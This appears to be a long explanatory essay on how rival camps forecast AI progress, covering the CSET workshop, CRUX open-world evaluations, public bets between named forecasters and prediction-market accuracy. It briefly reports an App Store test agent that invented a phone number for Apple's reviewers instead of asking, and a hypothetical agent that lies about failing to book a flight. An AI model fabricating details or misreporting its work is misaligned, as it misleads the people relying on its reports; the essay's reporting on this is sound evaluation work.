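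The two camps also agreed on six points of policy. They think nobody has solved the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They agree that today's AI should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Companies should have to disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test their models and protect whistleblowers, and governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing. Both camps consider the spread of AI through the economy generally good. They also think it would be dangerous for AI to improve itself rapidly in secret, and that governments should watch for this.

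None of these points concerns how fast companies should make their models more capable. The point about secrecy comes closest, because both camps want information about capability trends and safety incidents to reach the public quickly. Anthropic's heavy redaction of METR's assessment shows how far companies are from doing that. Someone who wants to speed up AI development and someone who wants to stop it could both sign this list, which makes it useful to legislators but doesn't resolve the disagreement about pace.

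The two camps still disagree about what test scores mean. The *AI 2027* team sees some tests of research engineering as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think a model can beat every expert on such a test and still be unable to do the expert's job. The *AI 2027* team also thinks developers will probably stop AI from making careless mistakes within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, also by Narayanan and Kapoor, discusses why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find.

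### What would tell the two views apart

A reader of the joint essay asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Narayanan has reportedly said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. To use this as a test, someone would have to decide what counts as working.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's account of its workshop, is more discouraging. It found that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because people on both sides can explain away results that go against them. Larsen is a co-author, and the acknowledgements thank Kapoor and Carlini for their part in the discussion.

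Workshop participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four:

- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of the research and makes it 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive. Bottlenecks appear, but the faster research soon overcomes them.
- *Fizzle.* AI does a growing share of the research, but each improvement gets harder to find, so capabilities level off fairly early.
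- *Amdahl's law.* AI speeds up some parts of the work, while the parts it can't do limit the overall pace.
- *Expanding pie.* Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs something new that only people can do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

Amdahl's law comes from computing and has a simple formula. If AI does a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people, then:

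Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI does 80% of the research work ten times as fast as before, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, research would go only five times as fast, because the other 20% would still take people as long as it does now. A hundredfold speed-up is possible only if AI does at least 99% of the work.

The formula also shows why an early measurement does little to resolve the disagreement. If AI did half the work instantly, research would go twice as fast, which is close to METR's later estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Someone who expects an explosion will see this as the first of many doublings, while someone who expects a bottleneck will say that AI took the easy half first and that the other half will limit the pace of research. They can agree on the number and the formula and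 still disagree about whether AI will ever do the rest.

Toner and colleagues give a similar example about AI models that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress take this as evidence that the models lack general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress think the models need better software tools and will quickly improve once they have them.

Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside AI companies if AI automated AI research. Some thought it was obvious that such a system would be good at many other things. Others thought it would need new data and a lot of slow trial and error to succeed in fields such as medicine or manufacturing. If the second group is right, governments may have time to respond after AI research is automated but before the effects reach everyone else.

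Participants still agreed that more data would help. Three of the indicators they suggested looked especially valuable and fairly easy to collect: how long a task AI can complete, how quickly training techniques are improving, and what researchers at AI companies say about their own work. The last two depend on what companies choose to release. A separate proposal, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, would track how researchers divide their time, how much AI research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions.

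The workshop also produced a ladder of research skills. Engineering is at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of a research programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two. They warned that there may be little evidence of progress on those skills until shortly before AI can do the whole job.

### Testing AI on long, messy tasks

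At the end of the joint essay, both sides said they were still working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures they describe. Kapoor and Narayanan also lead a testing project with other researchers, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations). It began with 17 people from universities, government, industry and nonprofits, including Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organise the CSET workshop.

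CRUX runs *open-world evaluations*, in which an AI system attempts one long, real task and people closely examine what it did. Narayanan told Princeton University that many teams had started doing this at about the same time. They did so because benchmarks can mislead in both directions, according to *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues.

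Benchmarks can make AI look better than it is because a computer has to be able to grade the answers. Any task precise enough for that is also precise enough to train on, and some of the software that companies use to test AI is also used to train it. Benchmarks also leave out most of the complications of real work. For example, software maintainers would reject many of the programming solutions that pass one popular benchmark's tests.

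Benchmarks can make AI look worse than it is because an agent may fail for a trivial reason, such as a web page that asks it to prove it is human. A person could deal with that in seconds, but nobody can stand by for hundreds of test runs. Large tasks are also expensive to test. Carlini spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. Few testers could afford to do that hundreds of times, so benchmarks measure what AI usually does on a small budget rather than the most it can do on a large one.

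The compiler also shows what goes wrong when testers don't say beforehand what they are measuring. It could compile the core of the Linux operating system, which impressed people who wanted to know whether agents could work productively for a long time. Others complained that it couldn't compile a beginner's first program without extra setup. Both groups were right, because they were judging it by different standards.

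CRUX's first experiment tested whether an agent could publish an app in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, which was the easy part, the agent had to publish a privacy policy, prepare screenshots, complete Apple's forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, using a program called OpenClaw that lets a model operate a computer. The researchers told it that it was being tested, partly so it would know when it could ask for help.

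The agent built a simple app for breathing exercises and submitted it in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost just $25. Nearly all the rest went to checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied.

The agent made two main errors. It forgot where to find the login details it had been given, so a person had to step in. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, which the researchers noticed only later. They stepped in four other times, because of Apple's rules or faults in their own setup. The finished app works well apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

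Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. So a project led by two people known for expecting slow change produced a warning that AI could soon cause disruption. That is a good sign that the project is fair, though both camps already expected AI to do well at routine tasks with a clear finish.

The method has serious limits. With one attempt at one task, luck may affect the result more than the difference between two models does. The tester's help can be hard to separate from the agent's work, and the agent may find a ready-made answer online. Nobody can rerun the experiment under identical conditions, because Apple's reviewers and the internet will have changed.

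### Two unpublished papers

CRUX's next published test, on AI research, was closer to the main point of dispute. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to test the skills at the top of CSET's ladder. They gave an agent the main question from an unpublished research paper, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade what the agent wrote. They call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

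They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal settings. The other, led by researchers at the University of Toronto, is about detecting when a type of model that works with tables of data has become less accurate on new data.

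The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model credits, extra computing power for experiments, and six days, including a one-day extension. The researchers also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable draft, but gave no hints about either question.

Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK institute gave the personality paper a 2, a "reject", and Viet Nguyen of Toronto gave the other a 1, a "strong reject". Africa found the choice of experiments "bizarre". Nguyen called it a "huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no signal could work after trying a few without success.

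According to the agents' records, both began with reasonable ideas, similar to the human authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first 14 hours and then never tried a new one, although it had 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both agents used less than half of their model credits.

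The agents could also get reviews from other AI systems. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the points that the human graders raised later. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims.

Before the experiment, 12 people connected with the project had predicted what would happen. One of them skipped some of the questions.

| Question | Prediction | Result |
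|---|---|---|
| Will the graders give at least a weak accept? | 30% chance (median) | No, they rejected both |
| Will the agents take shortcuts a skilled researcher would not? | 10 of 12 said yes | Yes |
| Will an agent get stuck on errors it can't resolve? | 9 of 11 said yes | No, agents overcame all but one obstacle |
| Will an agent report its results selectively? | 7 of 11 said yes | The researchers found no sign of it |
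| Will a paper have obvious formatting faults? | 7 of 11 said yes | Yes, both were over the page limit |

The forecasters were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering and honesty. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, debugged their own equipment, and abandoned attractive claims when the data contradicted them.

Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the Toronto experiment with a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the first model or its software had caused the failures. This agent had the opposite problem with money and spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It found a real dataset, whereas the first agent had mostly used artificial ones. Otherwise, the researchers judged that it failed in much the same ways.

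### Whether both sides should accept the result

Kirgis and colleagues include a section on their potential biases. They say that some of the core team are known for thinking that runaway superintelligence is unlikely, and that this could have affected how they designed the study and interpreted its results. They published the reviews and survey answers, along with the agents' records for the one paper that has since become public.

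But the graders were not independent. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and they co-wrote the study. Africa wrote, in a side comment he would have left out of a formal review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That is not necessarily a fault when the question is open. According to the list of contributions, Africa had also answered the survey, so he had forecast a result that he later helped decide. Stephan Rabanser, a core team member, co-wrote the Toronto paper and helped review the agents' work.

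I would not expect blind graders to have accepted either paper, given how many of the same faults the AI reviewers found.

A bigger problem is that Kirgis and colleagues did not give a human researcher the same question and the same six days. The original authors had taken months. The study also used only two papers, both of which Kirgis and colleagues chose to fit their own idea of good empirical research.

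We can use the survey to work out how much the rejections should change anyone's mind. If one person gave the agents a 10% chance of a weak accept and another gave the median of 30%, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3, so a neutral reader should favour the first person only slightly. One respondent said 95%, and the ratio between the 10% forecast and that one is 0.9 / 0.05, or 18. The result is therefore strong evidence against anyone who thought AI could already do this work in mid-2026, but weak evidence against Larsen or Lifland, whose median dates for strong AGI were seven and nine years away.

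People who expect fast progress could take some encouragement from the study. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can do good research, developers could use its judgements to train it to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers may simply have rejected everything.

They also accept that AI might speed up AI research without ever learning to do open-ended work like this. Companies may get most of their gains from tasks with a clear score, where agents already do well. In that case, an AI's failed attempt at a conference paper would not give either camp a reason to change its view.

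Nobody who wrote *AI 2027* co-wrote either CRUX paper or answered the survey. The first paper thanks Kokotajlo for conversations and Carlini for feedback. The funding came from a wider range of interests. Funders included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had paid for the 2023 collaboration on AI risk, and OpenAI supplied credits for testing its own model.

Kirgis and colleagues plan follow-up studies with more papers and stronger models, and have invited critics to join them in adversarial collaborations. Kokotajlo or Larsen could choose half the papers, and both camps could agree on graders who don't know which papers are by AI. Each camp could also forecast the scores for several years ahead. A single result would be weak evidence, but the two camps might expect very different scores by 2028.

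### The shared forecasts in late 2026

The forecast about benchmarks is coming true ahead of its deadline. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human experts' score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in spring 2026 that AI had reached the top of many prominent benchmarks, but not yet of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.

The forecast about everyday tasks runs to the end of 2029, so it is still unresolved, but the evidence so far fits it. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents' reliability has improved much more slowly than their average accuracy. The joint essay described a hypothetical agent that fails to book a flight and then lies about it, and the invented phone number in the App Store experiment was a milder example of this.

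The forecast that AI will not independently discover new science before 2029 is already contested. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes how a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008. The system ran on an unreleased Anthropic model, so Clark has a stake in the story. People built the system, and the conjecture was already well known, so the proof could be called either an independent discovery or a very good answer to a human question. The essay doesn't specify which would count. The two failed papers show that agents were still poor at some open-ended research that same year.

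The weakest part of the agreement may be its description of AI before strong AGI. The two camps wrote that such AI would mostly be a tool, unable to work on its own for long periods. Less than a year later, CRUX's agents worked for six days with very little help, though they worked badly.

They also wrote that AI research would accelerate, "but not dramatically so". The essay gives no figure, so it is unclear whether the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as dramatic.

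## Public bets between named opponents

A public bet needs exact terms and a date. If the two camps had bet on whether AI research would accelerate "dramatically", they would have had to agree on how much counts as dramatic. The loser pays, and anyone can look up who took which side. In 2002 Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly set up Long Bets, a public register of wagers that can run for decades. Wired explained that it was needed because people tend to remember only the few predictions that come true, when the people who made them want the credit.

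### Odds that both sides can accept

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, gave it more than 16%. They staked no money, but two people who state their probabilities this way can agree on odds in between, here from 8% to 16%, at which both expect to profit.

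Suppose they trade a contract that pays $100 if AI wins gold and nothing if it doesn't, at a price of $12. Taking their figures as exactly 8% and 16%:

- Yudkowsky buys. He thinks the contract is worth 0.16 × $100 = $16, so he expects to gain $4.
- Christiano sells. He receives $12 and expects to pay out 0.08 × $100 = $8, so he also expects to gain $4.

Both of them expect a profit at any price between $8 and $16. Betting also makes exaggeration expensive. If Christiano had claimed 1% while believing 8%, Yudkowsky could have offered him $2 for the contract, and Christiano would have had to back down or expect to lose $6.

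Long bets are poor investments, though, especially for the person who thinks the event is unlikely. Christiano would have to set aside $88 for nearly three and a half years to cover a possible loss. His expected gain of $4 is a return of about 1.3% a year, and he would probably earn more from a savings account.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

Yudkowsky expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful quite suddenly, while Christiano expects a more continuous rise. They looked for bets that would bear on this disagreement and found very few. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms of the one they had, which was about whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad would earn gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano separately gave less than a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem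 in any of those years.

The stake was "1 bit of epistemic credit", a likelihood ratio of 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, if AI won gold. If it did not, Christiano would earn a likelihood ratio of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, which is an eighth of a bit. He later added that neither man had thought about the question very carefully, so readers could reasonably change their minds less than that.

Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", the sudden version, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He thought a loss unlikely, however, so on the 2023 collaboration's measure of the value of information, the olympiad question was worth less than 1% as much to him as knowing for certain whether transformative AI would arrive by 2040.

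The bet had no outside judge. In a comment on a forecasting site's page about the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano explained how he would rule. An AI would get no partial credit. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

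In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Mowshowitz, in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), quotes the olympiad's president confirming Google's score. OpenAI hired its own graders, three former medallists for each problem. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods had not been disclosed before the contest, because extra time, hints or discarded attempts can turn a weak performance into a gold medal. Google's result was officially confirmed, so the bet could be settled without relying on OpenAI's self-reported score.

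A commenter on Christiano's original post reports that he confirmed the result, so Yudkowsky won. But neither system solved problem 6, the hardest, and Christiano had been more confident about that than about the medal. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for it.

The result was also less informative than either man could have known in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was rated 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. With a more typical set, the systems might have missed gold, or they might have solved a hard problem and shown a new ability. Epoch AI did credit them with unusual reliability for writing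 five proofs without a logical gap.

Neither man seems to have said publicly whether the result changed his view of how suddenly AI will advance. Christiano's promised move to 40% may have been out of date by then, because, as Mowshowitz notes, many people were already well above that figure for 2040. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get an easy set of problems, whereas OpenAI credited its medal to general-purpose training and more computing time. Christiano had promised to treat a loss as evidence against "a slow march of smooth ML scaling", but it is debatable whether this loss was such evidence. One commenter wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

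### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known sceptic about generative AI, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by that date.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn almost any new video game within hours |
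| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 early forecasters gave him a 17% chance. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and the two men asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

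The bettors will choose a panel of judges together and give it broad discretion. The judges will consider what is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, so that AI doesn't fail a task merely because nobody tried it. Ten completely separate systems would not count. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, the bettors limited it to proofs that build on mathematics that computers can already check, and suggested a test of 20 papers, all of which the AI must get right.

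The judges will rule only after 2027, so as of late 2026 none of the ten tasks has an official status. Evidence on two of them is mixed. Claude's compiler compiled the core of Linux but had trouble with a beginner's program, so it is hard to call bug-free. For the task about discoveries, the reported proof of a conjecture about quantum computing falls far short of Nobel-level work, and reviewers rejected both CRUX papers. A high score on an ordinary benchmark would not show, for example, that a model can recognize when to laugh, so the other eight tasks need tests like those the bettors describe.

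Even if AI does all six easier tasks, Brundage needs it to do two of the four hardest to win. Only the proof task has a clear pass mark, so the bet may depend on whether the judges think an AI's novel or screenplay deserves a prize. Brundage would lose if AI did only seven tasks, although many people would see that as a remarkable success for AI.

The result of the bet would be little help in deciding how fast AI *should* advance. Brundage expects very rapid progress but thinks there should be "brakes", and Marcus also worries about rapid progress unless researchers get much better at aligning AI with human values. They disagree enough about capability to bet at ten to one, but their views on the right pace are fairly close.

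### The Turing test by 2029

In the first wager on Long Bets, also about AI, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges exchange typed messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which is which. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) set the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

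Almost any chatbot can fool somebody for a few minutes, so the result depends on how hard the test is. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) published high-level rules and left the detailed procedure to a committee. Each session must include at least three trials, in which judges conduct interviews and then vote. The rules were useful in 2014, when the press announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. That test was not the one in the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil, who stood to gain from the claim, found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

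The bet runs until 2029. In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Two months earlier, traders on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* had given him 60%. The second question resolves in his favour only if the foundation that runs Long Bets announces him as the winner, so some of the difference may reflect doubt about whether anyone will organise the full test in time.

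### Betting on the end of the world

A person who expects human extinction has no reason to bet on it in the usual way, however sure she is, because she would have to pay if she lost and nobody would be left to pay her if she won.

The economist Bryan Caplan found a way round this by having the optimist pay first. In January 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. If the world ends, Yudkowsky will have had the money to spend in the meantime. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan quotes the central term, under which the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". That should be easy to judge, and it means Caplan would win even if AI had taken over and left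 people alive.

The odds are harder to interpret because the bet is also a loan. Repaying $200 on $100 after 13 years means paying interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation. Suppose Yudkowsky could invest the $100 at 5% above inflation. It would grow to about $189, and he would come out ahead on average if he thought the world had more than about a 6% chance of ending. If he could earn nothing above inflation, that chance would have to be more than 50%. A person who would otherwise borrow at 8% above inflation should take the deal even if she is certain that everyone will survive. So by accepting, Yudkowsky revealed very little about how worried he was.

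Caplan also has to trust him to pay. That is reasonable for $100 between public figures, but few people would lend a large sum without collateral to someone who expects the world to end before the loan is due.

Paying first doesn't solve the problem of reputation. The bet can only improve Caplan's record, because if he loses, nobody will be around in 2030 to notice. His win would also be weak evidence. If Yudkowsky had given the world a 30% chance of ending by then and Caplan had given it almost none, survival would favour Caplan's view by a factor of only 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4.

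Caplan has since made a second such bet, with Greg Colbourn. Others have tried to bet on something that would happen before a catastrophe. *Betting on AI risk* describes a common answer to why worried people don't act on their beliefs in the market, which is that they did, by buying Nvidia shares. But those shares rise if AI is powerful, whether or not it is dangerous, so an optimist would buy them too.

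Bets on economic growth have a similar drawback. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a bet on whether the world economy would grow very fast before the end of the world, but conceded that Yudkowsky would find it hard to win until the end was close. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a broader bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who expects AI to change the economy dramatically but is unsure whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if any of several dramatic changes has plausibly happened by the end of 2044.

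### Small stakes, chosen terms and disputed wording

One objection to these bets is that the sums are trivial for people whose careers rest on their opinions. In the Marcus–Brundage bet, both men have promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The usual reply is that the real stake is the public record, and there is some evidence for this. Yudkowsky took Caplan's doubts about AI more seriously because Caplan had never lost a public bet, though a person can also keep a perfect record by refusing every bet he might lose.

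Opponents also choose terms that suit them. Christiano thought this had happened in his bet, because Yudkowsky had picked the Christiano forecast he most disagreed with. The ten tasks come from Marcus's own essays. The best remedy is a larger set of bets, with each side proposing half. Five independent upsets, each worth one bit of evidence, would favour the winner by 32 to 1, whereas one would favour him by only 2 to 1. Christiano also wanted more bets. He and Yudkowsky looked for claims that Yudkowsky would consider very unlikely, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time.

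The other complaint is that bettors end up arguing about wording instead of the original question. Christiano had bet on an AI built before the 2025 olympiad, while Yudkowsky had said the capability would exist "by end of 2025". If a company had solved the problems that November, each man could have claimed to be right. Christiano wrote in advance that he would not love such a claim from Yudkowsky but that it would not be crazy. The July result prevented that dispute. Karnofsky handled the risk by letting his opponent, Caplan, decide what counts as plausible. That works if Caplan values his reputation for fairness more than $5,000, but strangers with no reputation to protect would need an outside judge.

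The clearest change of mind in the Christiano–Yudkowsky case came before the bet began. Christiano first thought that gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. When he had to name a number, he looked up past problems and the scores needed for medals, and within a week he had raised his estimate to 8%, even though AI had made no progress in that time.

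## Prediction markets on AI questions

In a *prediction market*, anyone can bet on either side of a question at the current price, which changes as people trade. Unlike a private bet, it doesn't require two people to find each other and agree on terms. This suits a public dispute because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can join without an invitation and make money by correcting it.

### From a price to a probability

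The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, like a smaller version of the one Yudkowsky and Christiano could have traded. People buy the contract if they think it is worth more than its price, which pushes the price up, and sell it if they think it is worth less, which pushes the price down. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains, people therefore read a price of X cents as a probability of X%.

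A market's price depends on how much money traders have as well as what they believe. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, recounts a debate among economists about this. Charles Manski showed in 2006 that a price need not equal the traders' average belief. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that, under one common assumption about how people treat risk, the price equals the average belief weighted by the money each trader has to trade with. Under that assumption, if a trader with $900 gives an event a 20% chance and a trader with $100 gives it 80%, the price would be 26 cents, although their unweighted average is 50%. In a market about AI, the traders with the most money may also own shares in AI companies.

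Of the main platforms, Kalshi and Polymarket take real money, while Manifold uses play money. Kalshi is an exchange that takes dollars and is regulated by the American government. Polymarket runs on a blockchain, and people can trade there under pseudonyms. Manifold lets its users write their own questions, so it has markets on AI topics too obscure for an exchange to list.

On Metaculus, people submit a probability or a range of dates instead of trading, and the site combines the forecasts and scores them later. Rich forecasters have no extra influence, and nobody has to lock up any money. But a person who spots a mistake in the combined forecast can't do much to correct it, because one more forecast among 1,700 hardly changes the result.

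### A market with almost no traders

Kalshi's system works only if a buyer can find a seller, and a question about a minor AI benchmark might attract three people in a week. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, devised the *logarithmic market scoring rule* for such cases. A program always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. It keeps count of the yes shares it has sold, *y*, and the no shares, *n*, and calculates:

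Cost = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the difference between the cost after her purchase and the cost before it. The price of a yes share is:

Price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The number *b* determines how much money it takes to move the price. Suppose *b* is 100 and nobody has traded yet, so the price is 50%. Buying 50 yes shares costs 100 × (ln(e^0.5 + 1) − ln 2), or about $28.10, and moves the price to about 62%. If the event happens, the shares pay $50 and the buyer gains about $21.90. If it doesn't, she loses her $28.10.

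These amounts are 100 × ln(0.622 / 0.5) and 100 × ln(0.378 / 0.5), and the logarithms give the rule its name. Each trade is a scored forecast, and the trader earns money only by improving on the previous forecast. As with the Brier score, she does best on average by moving the price to the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is 62%, her expected profit is about $3.

Whoever sets up the market can lose at most 100 × ln 2, or about $69. That is a low price for a forecast, but distorting the forecast is also cheap. Someone who knows the real chance is 50% and wants the public to see 90% has to spend about $161 and should expect to lose only $51 of it.

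When someone manipulates a market's price, other traders can profit by pushing it back. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) cites theory and experiments suggesting that manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because the money they lose rewards informed traders for finding the right price. But this only works if other traders notice the manipulation. *ForesightFlow* (2026) describes an "authority paradox", in which markets tend to gain public credibility while they still have few traders and a large order can easily move the price. A company that wanted journalists to report a certain date for its next model might decide it was worth spending $51 to move the price.

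### Accuracy on other subjects

Prediction markets have a good record on elections. Maresca cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, with 964 polls from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time.

How well a price is calibrated depends on the subject and on how far away the event is. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket with what happened. On Kalshi, political contracts that traded at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price paid out about 69% of the time. Political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges, and prices in most subjects were too close to 50% when the event was more than a month away.

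Le measured this with a slope:

ln(true chance / (1 − true chance)) = slope × ln(price / (1 − price))

A slope of 1 means prices are well calibrated, and a higher slope means they are too close to 50%. For contracts with more than a month to run, the slope was 1.73 in politics and 0.96 in entertainment. A price of 10 cents would therefore mean about a 2% chance in politics and an 11% chance in entertainment, before a separate correction for any general bias towards yes or no. Le had no category for AI, so readers don't know which conversion to use for an AI contract priced at 10 cents.

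Prices can also be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to the subject of the bet. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million sports trades on Kalshi and found that prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near the end. A bet that several games would all go a certain way cost more than the prices of the separate games implied, and the markup grew with the number of games. A single contract on a chain of events like the one in *AI 2027* might be overpriced in the same way.

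### Accuracy on AI

Most of the evidence on AI comes from Metaculus. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, an early study, found an average Brier score of 0.2027, not far below the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. The forecasters' probabilities were not very informative, but they reflected about the right amount of uncertainty. With perfect calibration, the same probabilities would have scored 0.2032, about the same as a forecaster who is always 72% confident and right 72% of the time.

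By 2023, the accuracy of Metaculus's AI forecasts was publicly disputed. The community's average Brier score, where 0 is perfect and a coin flip gets 0.25, was 0.237 on AI questions and 0.126 on all subjects. A critic called the AI forecasts close to random. Metaculus replied that they clearly beat simple baselines, that the criticism relied on a small subset of the questions, and that the correct score was 0.207, which is better than a coin flip. That score is still only about 17% of the way from a coin flip to a perfect forecast, while 0.126 is about halfway. Metaculus's forecasts were better on questions that asked for a number or a date than on yes-or-no questions.

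An early tally also suggests that how a site combines forecasts matters a lot. A year before the answers were known, the Metaculus community's forecasts on 13 AI questions had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than always saying 50%. Metaculus' own aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records, averaged 0.107 on the same questions. With only 13 questions, luck could account for much of the difference.

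It isn't clear whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated it. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, both experts and superforecasters underestimated it. Answers also arrive slowly. Questions in the AI Progress Tournament ran from six months to more than six years, and only 69 of the 111 had a clear answer by June 2023.

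### Dates for general AI

Metaculus has two well-known questions about when someone will build a general AI system and announce it publicly. The harder one requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, show expert knowledge in many fields, and control a robot well enough to assemble a model car from instructions. The other, about "weakly general" AI, has easier requirements and doesn't involve a robot.

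| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | 2026 | October 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | May 2027 | July 2032 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the March 2026 figure comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. The forecast date for the harder question moved about 25 years closer within a year and has hardly changed since, even though AI has improved a great deal. The forecast date for weakly general AI has moved further away.

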